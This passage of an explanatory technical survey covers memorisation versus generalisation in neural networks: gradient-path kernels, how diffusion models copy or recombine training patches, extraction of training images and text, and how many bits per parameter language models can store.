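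This gives one kernel machine per training step, and their sum is exactly the trained model. All these machines combine into a single one if the coefficients stay constant, as they do for the classifiers described above, and the starting output is the same for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure the second condition by setting the last layer's weights to 0 before training.

The kernel stays symmetric because each input is labelled as belonging to the training set or not, and its gradients are computed differently in the two cases. The same photograph can therefore have different similarities to another picture depending on whether it is labelled as a training example. The resulting identity is correct, but the kernel differs from an ordinary measure of how alike two pictures are.

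The exact formula reproduced a small network's outputs to within rounding error on a problem with three classes of 1,000 points each. On MNIST, the older formula with one gradient per step matched a convolutional network poorly, but averaging the query's gradient over 200 points along each step gave a close match. To do this, Bell and colleagues had to save the parameters at every step and compute gradients for every training image each time.

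Unlike a Gaussian kernel, the kernel in the three-class problem took larger values in most directions as the query moved away from the training data, while the estimated uncertainty fell. Its values were not proportional to ordinary distance. Such a network does not return to its starting value on unfamiliar inputs the way a lookup table would, and it can be most confident where there is no training data.

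*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) presents the exact formula as a practical tool for splitting a prediction into contributions from the training examples. As we saw with the linear model, these contributions do not measure how the prediction would change if an example were removed from the training set.

### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Domingos's main proof uses every training example in every step. Most practical training computes each step from a small random batch, and often modifies the step further. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to four such methods. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches but is otherwise unmodified, the result is

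average final f(x) = starting f(x) + average of (1/n) Σ ∫ rᵢKₜ(x, xᵢ) dt + an error of order η,

where η is the learning rate. Both averages are over the random choice of batches, so the formula describes the mean of many training runs and need not fit any one of the networks.

| Method | Change to the step | Change to the formula | Order of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Uses random batches | None, on average | η |
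| SGD with momentum | Also adds earlier gradients, with decreasing weight | Compares the query's present gradient with the examples' earlier ones | η |
| RMSprop | Shrinks steps for parameters whose recent gradients were large | Gives those parameters less weight in the kernel | η |
| Adam | Does both | Both changes | √η |

If each step keeps 90% of the previous momentum, for example, a gradient from ten steps ago still counts 35% as much as the newest one.

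The theorems do not give the size of the error for any particular network, because √η, which is about 0.03 at a learning rate of 0.001, is multiplied by an unspecified constant. The proofs also assume that the output and the error are smooth functions of the parameters. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, this excludes hinge units, whose output has a kink, although several of their own experiments use them. For Adam, the proofs also assume that the memory of past gradients covers more steps as the learning rate shrinks, whereas practitioners usually keep its length fixed.

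### Errors that training cannot correct

Guo and colleagues also link the error that remains after training to the kernel's null space, which consists of the patterns of error that training cannot reduce. Suppose each input is a pair (u, v), where u and v are each 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the true answer is 2u + v + uv. A linear model can learn the first two terms. The third remains as error, but it pulls each weight up on half the inputs and down on the other half, so the weights don't change. This leftover error lies in the null space. Guo and colleagues prove that, once training has settled, the probability that the remaining error lies close to the null space tends to 1 as the learning rate tends to zero.

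The proof uses the error over all possible inputs, as if the training data were unlimited. A network that has fitted random labels on a finite training set has no training error left, so its training has settled, but its errors on new inputs can still take any value. The theorem concerns errors that more data of the same kind would not correct, so it does not explain the gap between training and test error.

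One of their experiments shows that a finite training set can leave part of a network untrained. A network with six hinge units had to learn y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. In one version, a unit became active only above 2, so training never changed its parameters. This unit resembles a table row that training never reached. For inputs above 2, it added an untrained amount to the prediction. The test error fell steadily in a version where every unit was active somewhere in the training range, but stayed higher in the version with the idle unit.

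The image experiments are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and found that the gradients for 5 to 9 did not form separate clusters. They take this and similar results as signs that the network mainly memorises and interpolates. But nothing in its training rewarded telling 5 to 9 apart, so a network with excellent rules for the first five digits could give the same result. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits also had partial success with printed ones, doing relatively well on seven of the ten.

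They also report that, after training on their circle task, a straight boundary in the space of gradients separates the two classes. This adds little, because Courtois and colleagues had already shown that such a boundary must exist for any two-class network that classifies correctly and has a linear last layer. The gradients include the inputs to that layer, so the network's output is itself a weighted sum of gradient entries that separates the classes. All these networks were small, with at most three convolutional layers, and the image similarity comparisons covered at most 200 images at a time.

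### Filling in an outline

Courtois and colleagues studied extrapolation with a task that has a simple exact solution. The input is the outline of a shape, and the output should be the filled shape. A program only has to scan each row of pixels from left to right, count the outline pixels it has passed, and fill in the row while the count is odd. A deep network with suitable parameters could do the same.

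A U-Net, a convolutional network that turns one image into another, was trained on 10,000 outlines. The area shared by the predicted and true shapes reached 99.80% of the area covered by either. On a much more intricate shape, this figure dropped to 51%, so the network had not learned the exact method.

Courtois and colleagues see this as support for Domingos's view that networks only interpolate between known examples. The support is weak because they could not compute the kernel for this network and trained it with an optimiser that his theorem does not cover. The network may also have learned a rule that works for most shapes and fails on complicated ones.

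Their smaller experiments suggest the opposite. In one, the input was a row of 64 pixels with two marks, and the network had to decide whether a pixel in the middle lay between them. Ordinary distance between rows does not predict the answer, because two rows at the same distance from a third can have different answers. A network trained on 1,024 examples by plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. Under the tangent kernel, the rows most similar to a given row were those that shared exactly one mark with it.

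Courtois and colleagues designed a network with only two channels (parallel sets of filters) per layer that could carry out the exact method for filling in whole rows of 128 pixels. Training had to start close to this solution to find it, unless the network had at least eight channels per layer. After training on 10,000 of the more than 200 trillion possible rows with ten marks, the network filled in rows with twenty marks with an error of about 0.0000001.

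Slight changes to the design spoiled this result. With wider filters in one layer, training no longer found the solution. With many more layers, it found an approximation whose error rose from about 0.0001 on rows with four marks to 0.01 on rows with twenty. The weighted sum over training examples has the same form for all of these designs, so it doesn't indicate which ones will learn to count.

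## Image generators that copy and image generators that do not

Theory gives a more definite result for image generators than Domingos's formula does. The network that would score best on their training objective is known exactly, and it can only reproduce training images. If a generator makes a new image, its training must not have reached that solution.

### Making an image by removing noise

Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and many other image generators are diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from images. Each training step takes a clean image, adds random noise of some strength σ to every pixel, and adjusts the network so that its output is closer to the clean image. Many generators also take a caption as input.

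To make an image, the program starts from pure noise x. The network computes an estimate D(x) of the clean image, and the program moves x part of the way towards it. It then repeats this with less noise. When the noise falls from σ to σ′, a simple version of the step is

new x = D(x) + (σ′/σ)(x − D(x)).

Halving the noise therefore moves x halfway to the estimate. The first estimates are blurred because strong noise hides almost everything. Later estimates add detail.

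### The best denoiser for a finite training set

Training minimises the average squared distance between the network's output and the clean image. For any one noisy image x, the output with the smallest average squared distance is the mean of all the clean images it could have come from, weighted by their probabilities. With n equally likely training images x₁, …, xₙ and Gaussian noise, this gives

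D(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2σ²).

The ideal denoiser is therefore a weighted average of the training images. The Gaussian kernel gives closer images more weight, and σ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Suppose each image is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. Cancelling the factors that the two weights share leaves

D(x) = (e^(x/σ²) − e^(−x/σ²)) / (e^(x/σ²) + e^(−x/σ²)) = tanh(x/σ²).

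At x = 0.2 and σ = 1, the denoiser outputs 0.197, a blend of the two points, because with that much noise x could have come from either. At σ = 0.1 it outputs 1.000, because x could hardly have come from −1.

Suppose the two points were drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best denoiser for the whole curve is x/(1 + σ²). In the table, both denoisers start at x = 0.2, and the noise halves at each step.

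| Noise σ | x, two points | Output, two points | x, whole curve | Output, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.197 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.661 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| 0.25 | 0.430 | 1.000 | 0.135 | 0.127 |
| 0.125 | 0.715 | 1.000 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

The denoiser for the whole curve generates 0.130, a new value, while the denoiser for the two points generates a copy of +1. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains the copying as a feedback loop. As x gets closer to a training image, that image gains weight, which pulls x closer still. At low noise, the ideal denoiser is a nearest-neighbour rule that returns the stored image instead of its label.

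A classifier can fit its training set exactly and still predict well. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) stress that a diffusion model cannot do this, because one that reaches the lowest training loss only copies its training images. They also distinguish novelty (not copying) from fidelity (matching the true distribution of images); a generator of pure noise, for example, is entirely novel but has no fidelity.

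### Copies from working generators

Image generators in public use copy some of their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues searched for copies in Stable Diffusion, a model with 890 million parameters trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally leads to different images, so they suspected copying when at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical.

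"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports recovering over a hundred near-exact copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including photographs of identifiable people and company logos. An image counted as a copy only if it was close to a particular training image, so a recognisable picture of Barack Obama did not count if it resembled him but no specific photograph.

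Copying was thus rare even for the images most likely to be copied. Stable Diffusion also had only about 5.6 parameters per training image, far too few to store every image in recognisable detail, so it can't be a complete lookup table, though it can store some of the images.

Small generators copy training images more readily. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the same team trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. The models generated about 1.05 million images, which included copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.6% of the dataset.

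An image generated from a training caption may resemble the training image only because the caption describes it. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) allows for this by comparing suspected copies with images generated from 300 control captions. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the test confirmed copying for 35 of 61 suspected images, with no false alarms among the controls. Most of the copying remained in Realistic Vision 5.1, a model that other developers made by training Stable Diffusion further, where the test confirmed 30 of the 61.

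### Two networks with no images in common

Agreement between separately trained networks helps show what a generator does when it isn't copying. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) used a strict version of this test. They trained two networks on separate sets of N small photographs of faces, with no images in common, then started both from the same noise.

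When trained on 1 to 100 photographs, each network reproduced one of its own training images. With 1,000, the output resembled a training image but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble any image in either training set. The networks' denoising error was the same on training and test images at every noise level.

The agreement between the two networks rules out a lookup table of whole images, since two tables with no entries in common would return different faces. It doesn't show that the networks learned the right distribution, because two networks with the same bias would make the same mistakes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore treat the images' high quality as a sign of a suitable bias, not proof.

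They looked for that bias in how the networks remove noise. Near any given image, a network acts as if it split the image into patterns, kept the strong ones and shrank the weak ones. If the patterns are fixed, the best factor by which to multiply a pattern of strength c is c²/(c² + σ²), where σ is the noise level. With σ = 1, a denoiser should keep 90% of a pattern of strength 3 but only 20% of one of strength 0.5. In the trained networks, the patterns changed with the image and were ripples along its contours and across its smooth areas. The networks partly used such ripples even when trained on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, so the preference does not come from the photographs alone.

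As the training set grows, image generators pass through a stage between copying and generalising that has its own kind of output. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* tracks these outputs as "spurious patterns", a term from the study of memory models for stable outputs that match no stored item. On CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches, the share of spurious patterns rose and then fell as the training set grew past the point where copying gave way to generalisation. Smaller networks reached that point with fewer images.

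### Images assembled from patches

Image generators trained on different photographs could produce the same faces and still be lookup tables of small image patches. Two sets of 100,000 faces with no photograph in common may still contain almost the same patches of cheek, hair and background.

Kamb and Ganguli worked out what an image generator would produce if it could only use patches. They studied convolutional networks without attention, a mechanism that directly connects distant parts of an image. In these networks, each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it, and the same filters apply everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output.

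The best denoiser under these restrictions has almost the same formula as before. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch of the noisy image with every patch q from every position in every training image:

D(x) at a pixel = Σ w_q × (centre pixel of q) / Σ w_q,

where w_q = exp(−(distance from q to the surrounding patch)² / 2σ²).

A generator restricted only by shift symmetry could produce only shifted copies of whole training images. With locality alone, it could mix patches from different images, but each patch would have to stay in its original position. With both restrictions, it can place a patch from any part of any training image anywhere in the new one. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles, every pixel of the finished image equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

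The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser for whole images can generate only those two. The patch version can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 patch around it. It can generate a white stripe two pixels wide, because the patch around each stripe pixel has six white pixels and three black ones, but not a stripe one pixel wide, where the patch has three white pixels and six black ones. The number of images it can generate grows exponentially with image size.

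Kamb and Ganguli then gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. They had to set the patch width at each noise level to suit the trained network, but fitted nothing else. They measured r², the share of the variation in the network's image that the formula accounts for. For two network designs and four sets of small images, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96.

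This is strong evidence because the formula predicts individual new images, not just averages. For one network design trained on faces, the version of the formula with fixed positions fitted better. That network could use the whole image, and eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all the photographs.

These small generators therefore behave much like a lookup table of patches, but they do not necessarily store the patches one by one. The network runs without the training set, which is needed to evaluate the formula. In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) also built the patch formula separately from two training sets with no images in common, and both versions produced nearly the same images. The output depends mostly on what the patches of different images share, as in the well-filled rows of Chatterjee's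 tables.

The patch formula cannot keep a whole object consistent. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one side of an image takes shape without information about the other. Kamb and Ganguli's networks, trained on pictures of clothes, produced trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula predicted these errors too.

Attention can supply some of the coherence that the patch formula does not account for. On CIFAR-10, the formula's predictions of images from a network with attention had a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser of whole images. Most commonly, the network's image resembled the formula's patchwork but contained a recognisable object on a smoother background.

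### How large a patch can be before the formula copies

If the patch grows to cover the whole image, the local formula turns back into the ideal denoiser and copies. Hunt and colleagues calculate where the change happens from how well a noisy patch identifies the training image it came from. Picking out one of n equally likely images takes ln n units of information. If the patch provides more than that, nearly all the weight falls on a single training image and the formula copies its pixel. Otherwise, many images share the weight.

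When the noise is strong, each pixel provides information in proportion to 1/σ², so a patch L pixels wide provides an amount proportional to L²/σ². Setting this equal to ln n gives a critical width proportional to

σ√(ln n).

Increasing the training set from a thousand images to a million doubles ln n but widens the critical patch by only 41%, whereas halving the noise halves the patch's width. The effect of noise helps explain why trained networks use smaller patches as the noise falls, since a patch should be as wide as possible without identifying a single image.

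In one example that started at σ = 1, patches 7 pixels wide gave the best result on a test image. With 15-pixel-wide patches, the formula restored a training image perfectly but did badly on the test image. With 5-pixel-wide patches, it did not copy, but it left out context that would have helped.

The same reasoning suggests why Nasr and colleagues found copies by searching for duplicates. Identifying one image among 160 million different ones takes ln(160,000,000) ≈ 18.9 units. If 1,000 of the 160 million are the same image, identifying that image takes only ln(160,000) ≈ 12.0 units.

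Hunt and colleagues also explain why generators don't need impossibly large training sets. For images with the statistics of natural scenes, the logarithm of the number of training images needed to avoid copying grows like the image width to the power ε, where ε is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If 10,000 images are enough at one width and ε = 0.2, doubling the width raises the requirement to about 39,000. If the logarithm grew in proportion to the number of pixels instead, doubling the width would raise the requirement to 10¹⁶.

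The predicted boundary agreed well with experiments on artificial data. For photographs, Hunt and colleagues could calculate only an upper bound on the information, which makes that test less precise. The theory also covers only the patch formula and similar ones, and omits anything else that training contributes. Networks with attention followed the formula closely after 10 to 30 epochs, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, but the match then slowly declined. This could mean that the networks were learning larger structures or starting to copy.

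### Training that stops before copying starts

Many networks are large enough to copy their training sets, yet still produce new images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, 2025) found that such networks learn to make good images long before they learn to copy. They trained networks with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

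Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training photographs, n. Copying began after about 300n steps, which is roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 10 million for 32,768. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would begin before image quality stopped improving.

Bonnaire and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the networks copied a photograph once they had seen it often enough. That explanation fit the runs with 512 photographs per step, because 300n steps show each one about 150,000 times, whatever n is. When they instead used every photograph in every step, all the networks had seen each of their photographs equally often after a given number of steps, but the time to copying still grew in proportion to n.

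They attribute the delay to the shape of the ideal denoiser, which has to change abruptly between one training image and the next when the noise is low. In the example with two points, tanh(x/σ²) has a slope of 100 at x = 0 when σ = 0.1, while the denoiser for the whole bell curve has a slope of 0.99. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so they come close to the bell-curve denoiser long before they reach the two-point one. Arpit and colleagues saw the same order in classifiers, which learned simple patterns before they memorised wrong labels.

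Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, also find that imprecision helps reduce copying. In a two-dimensional model they could solve exactly, errors in the denoiser smoothed out its sharp pull towards single training points. In trained networks, the gap between training and test performance appeared at intermediate noise levels.

Wider networks reached both stages sooner in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments. If the training set is large enough for the network's size, the network can't represent the ideal denoiser, so it won't copy however long it trains. With a smaller training set, the network avoids copying only if training stops in time.

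Marion and Wu checked how long networks train before they start copying, using 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10 and networks of 3 to 201 million parameters. This time again grew in proportion to the number of images. Larger networks started copying sooner but made better images before then, which would not be expected from a simple trade-off between network size and training set size.

The usual tests of image quality did not detect the copying. These tests measure how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones. Marion and Wu obtained nearly the same distance whether the real images came from the training set or the test set, even while the network was starting to copy. The two sets have such similar distributions that images copied from the training set also match the distribution of the test set. The generalisation gap, which is the difference between the two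 distances, is therefore almost useless for detecting whether a generator copies.

Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large generators do not copy because copying would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows. This explanation is plausible for a typical image, although it extrapolates from much smaller networks and datasets. It does not hold for images with many duplicates in the training data, some of which Stable Diffusion has copied. Marion and Wu think the more important open question is what networks learn before they start copying.

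## Text and facts stored in language models

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues searched language models for stored text several years before anyone searched Stable Diffusion for stored images. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

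### Verbatim extraction

The usual test gives a model the start of a passage from its training set and checks whether the model continues it word for word. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted a string as memorised if the model produced the second half from the first while always picking the most probable token. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues gave their model 64 tokens and required it to reproduce the next 48 exactly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Carlini's later studies found that larger models memorise more, as Li notes in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

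How much a model stores of a fact also depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the training data. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted secrets in the training data of an adapter, a small set of new weights added to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. Each secret was a random eight-digit number, which takes 26.4 bits to specify. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a secret that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. When training instead rewarded correct answers among those the model sampled itself, the adapter stored nothing about these secrets, because the model never produced one.

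Extraction is an imperfect test of storage. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that asks for 2^100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply will produce those digits whether or not it has stored them. Extraction can also miss stored information. In some of their experiments, Morris and colleagues could use the probabilities a model assigned to passages to tell quite reliably which ones it had trained on, although they could extract none of them.

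### Counting stored bits

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by compression instead. If a model gives a text the probability p, a standard method called arithmetic coding can write that text in about −log₂ p bits. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter the code. Some of that saving comes from knowing the language in general, so a second model, the reference, supplies the length that general knowledge would achieve. The memorised part is

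bits memorised = log₂(p_model / p_reference),

or zero if the reference predicts the text better. Suppose a sentence takes 40 bits under the reference and 10 under the trained model. The trained model has then memorised 30 bits of it. If both models can work out 2^100, both give the digits a high probability, and the measure comes out near zero.

Nobody has a perfect reference for real text, so Morris and colleagues began with random strings, which a model can only store, like Zhang and colleagues' random labels. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 (2^11), so it took exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits to encode.

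In one study, models with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters were trained on sets of strings for a million steps each. Models with enough capacity stored small sets completely. On larger sets, storage levelled off at between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 of the strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision was not used for storage. Gradient descent may miss ways of storing the strings more efficiently, so these figures are lower bounds on what the models could hold.

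When the language models were trained on more random strings than they could store, they saved part of the code length on nearly all of them, by amounts that clustered around an average. A lookup table with too few rows would instead store some strings whole and drop the rest.

### When the capacity is full

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated web text. As the training set grew, the number of memorised bits rose until it approached the model's capacity, and then fell. Test loss worsened as the information in the training set approached that capacity and improved quickly once the information exceeded it. This is double descent, with both the data and the model measured in bits. They suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads to generalisation. They say grokking begins at this point, although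 the term usually refers to a change during training.

The number of memorised bits falls partly because of how it is measured. One reference was a model of the same size trained on all the available text. A model trained on nearly all of that text is almost the same as this reference, so it can save hardly any more bits than the reference does. The other was a larger model, which predicts most text better than a small one regardless of what the small one has stored.

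The extraction results, which don't depend on a reference, support the same conclusion. With very small training sets, every passage could be extracted from its first 32 tokens. With large ones, the success rate on training passages fell to almost exactly the rate on passages outside the training set. The remaining successes on this deduplicated text were therefore due to good prediction.

That holds for the average passage, but not for unusual ones. Morris and colleagues looked at the 20 most memorised passages in a 20-million-parameter model trained on more English text than it could hold. All but three contained text in other languages, such as Japanese or Hebrew, which makes them rare examples of the kind Feldman describes in his long-tail argument. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

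### Why other measurements give different figures

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts a model can store. They wrote biographies of made-up people in English sentences, giving each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Apart from the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. With a million names drawn from 160 million possible ones, each name adds about log₂(160) = 7.3 bits, so the whole set contains about 55 million bits.

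After training on each fact 1,000 times, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After training on each fact 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the million biographies would take roughly 27 million parameters.

Tan and colleagues used random strings like those of Morris and colleagues, but trained adapters on top of existing models.

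| Source | What the model stored | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 100,000 to 20 million | 3.5 to 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on that model | Random strings | 12,000 to 197,000 | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | Synthetic facts | 1 million to 500 million | About 2 |
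| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | Synthetic facts | 1 million to 500 million | About 1 |

Part of the difference arises because Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also have to learn the sentences around them. Models trained on a single fixed wording of each biography stored slightly fewer facts, because they used some of their capacity for the wording.

The amount of training differs even more. Training for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step would present each of 64,000 strings 32,000 times, far more often than Allen-Zhu and Li presented their facts. Tan and colleagues found that training the whole model for 16,000 steps gave 3.04 bits per parameter, and continuing to 256,000 steps raised this to 3.95.

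Adapters are also limited because they can change the output only through the fixed network around them. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter to an untrained network whose fixed output layer could never give any token a probability above about 2%. The adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, which rose to 3.23 when they added one trainable number that scaled the outputs. Any figure for bits per parameter therefore depends on the data, the training and where the parameters sit.

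Whether a model can use a fact also depends on how many ways the training text words it. Allen-Zhu and Li report from their earlier work that a model trained on a single wording of each biography can reproduce the text word for word and still fail almost every question about it, even after further training on how to answer such questions. A model trained on many wordings of each biography can answer them. With a single wording, the stored fact can be retrieved only by a prompt that resembles the original text, much as a table row can be retrieved only with its key.

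Real training data also contains much besides useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on data with seven times as much worthless text as useful text, presenting each fact 100 times. The models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the worthless text. When a special token was put in front of every useful passage, they stored half as much. The domain name of a reliable website could serve the same purpose as the token.

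### How much of the training set could fit

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes.

Spread over the training set, the model's capacity is about 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot store a complete copy. Even if each token added only 1 bit beyond what is predictable from general knowledge of the language, a complete copy would need about 500 times the model's capacity.

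The model could still store exact copies of selected passages. If storing a passage exactly takes 2 bits per token beyond general knowledge, 28.8 billion bits would cover 14.4 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the training set. That is as much text as 144,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, although it would leave no room for anything else. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has stored a licence, a speech or a poem that appears on thousands of websites.

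The calculation extrapolates to an 8-billion-parameter model, which is 400 times as large as the largest one whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured. They also trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but for a different test, of how well a model's loss distinguishes training passages from new ones. They predicted the results with a formula that was fitted to small models and includes capacity as a term. For the largest model and training sets of three sizes, the predicted scores were 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing. This supports the assumption that capacity keeps growing with size, but it is only an indirect check of the 3.6. However, the conclusion about a complete copy would hold even if the calculation were wrong by a factor of 100.

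### Estimating size from obscure facts

If facts take up space in a model, the number it can recall should indicate its size. Li used this to estimate the sizes of commercial models, which their developers seldom disclose. His test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the year a little-known museum opened or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits to specify, and a model cannot work them out by reasoning.

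The share of correct answers rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size across 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. For a single new model, his 90% range extends about threefold in either direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters has a range of about 330 billion to 3 trillion. The method underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer some questions.

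Newer models recalled obscure facts no better than older ones of the same size. Li compared this with a published trend that the capability of models of a given size doubles every three and a half months. If recall of obscure facts had followed that trend, accuracy would have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, which could be chance. Better training methods seem to improve how well a model of a given size reasons without increasing how many facts it can store.

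Li's selection of questions probably makes the method look better than it is. He dropped any question that a weaker model in a small comparison group answered correctly and a stronger one did not, which favours questions that stronger models answer better. The estimates also come from one researcher at a company, and depend more on the fitted line than on any exact figure for bits per parameter.

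A language model can invent an answer when asked for a fact it has not stored, whereas a lookup table would return a blank. Li asked several generations of models about a hacking contest at his old university. In May 2024, GPT-4o answered that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

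Language models of this kind are transformers, which alternate two types of layer. Attention layers carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same form as a memory that looks up values by their keys. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes it out as a sum. Without the constant terms, it is

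output = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · k_m)v_m.

x is the list of numbers that represents the current position. Each k is a key and each v is its value, and both are parameters set by training. The dot product measures how well x matches a key, and f typically turns negative matches into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If x is (0.9, 0.2) and the layer's keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output is 0.9 times the first value plus 0.2 times the second. If the first value raises the score of the token "Paris" and the second raises the score of "London", the output mostly raises the score of "Paris".

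A transformer's feed-forward layer adds up every entry that matches at all, whereas a lookup table would return one. Geva and colleagues proposed that each key in the layer responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that usually follow that pattern. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) credits them with showing this. The keys are not stored examples, unlike those in a kernel machine.

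Every feed-forward layer can be written this way, including one that computes a rule, so the formula alone is not evidence of memorisation. Experiments only partly support the idea that facts are stored mainly in these layers. In Tan and colleagues' small model, adapters on feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters on attention layers, with nearly the same number of parameters, stored 2.03. But when Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, the remaining parameters still stored about 2 bits each after 1,000 presentations. Capacity fell only with 100 presentations, by a factor of more than 1.5. Feed-forward layers may therefore learn facts faster without being the only layers that can store them.

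### Why a stored fact is hard to explain

In a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*, a team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, looks up the sport of each of 1,500 athletes. The team traced this ability to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 units, but could not explain how those layers get from the name to the sport.

They then argued against expecting such an explanation for pure fact lookup. Explaining a network usually means breaking its calculation into meaningful steps. For example, an image classifier may detect edges, then combine them into shapes. This works because edges appear in many images and help to identify what the images show. In pure memorisation, by definition, no feature shared between examples helps to predict the answer. Many athletes are called George, for instance, but the name doesn't help to predict their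 sport.

Any intermediate number that affects the answer must then be an arbitrary mixture of individual cases. For example, one unit might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other numbers for everyone else. The only way to describe this unit completely is to list its outputs, which form a lookup table, and the network's answer is a sum of such tables. The team concludes that the lookup can't be explained in meaningful steps, except in the trivial sense of writing out the whole table.

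We can write the units of any network, including one that generalises, as tables over a finite set of inputs. A network that generalises differs in also having a shorter description than the tables, as in Freeborn's compression test.

The argument holds for a completely arbitrary list, but few real facts are that arbitrary. The team found that a surname gives some clue to an athlete's sport. English plurals, like past tenses, mostly follow a rule. The team calls such cases "memorisation with rules of thumb" and expects only the exceptions to be hard to explain. The argument also leaves open how the network organises the lookup. The network might reach the correct answer by adding up weak guesses from each unit, much as Chatterjee's tables combined many poor ones.

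### Removing recitation from the weights

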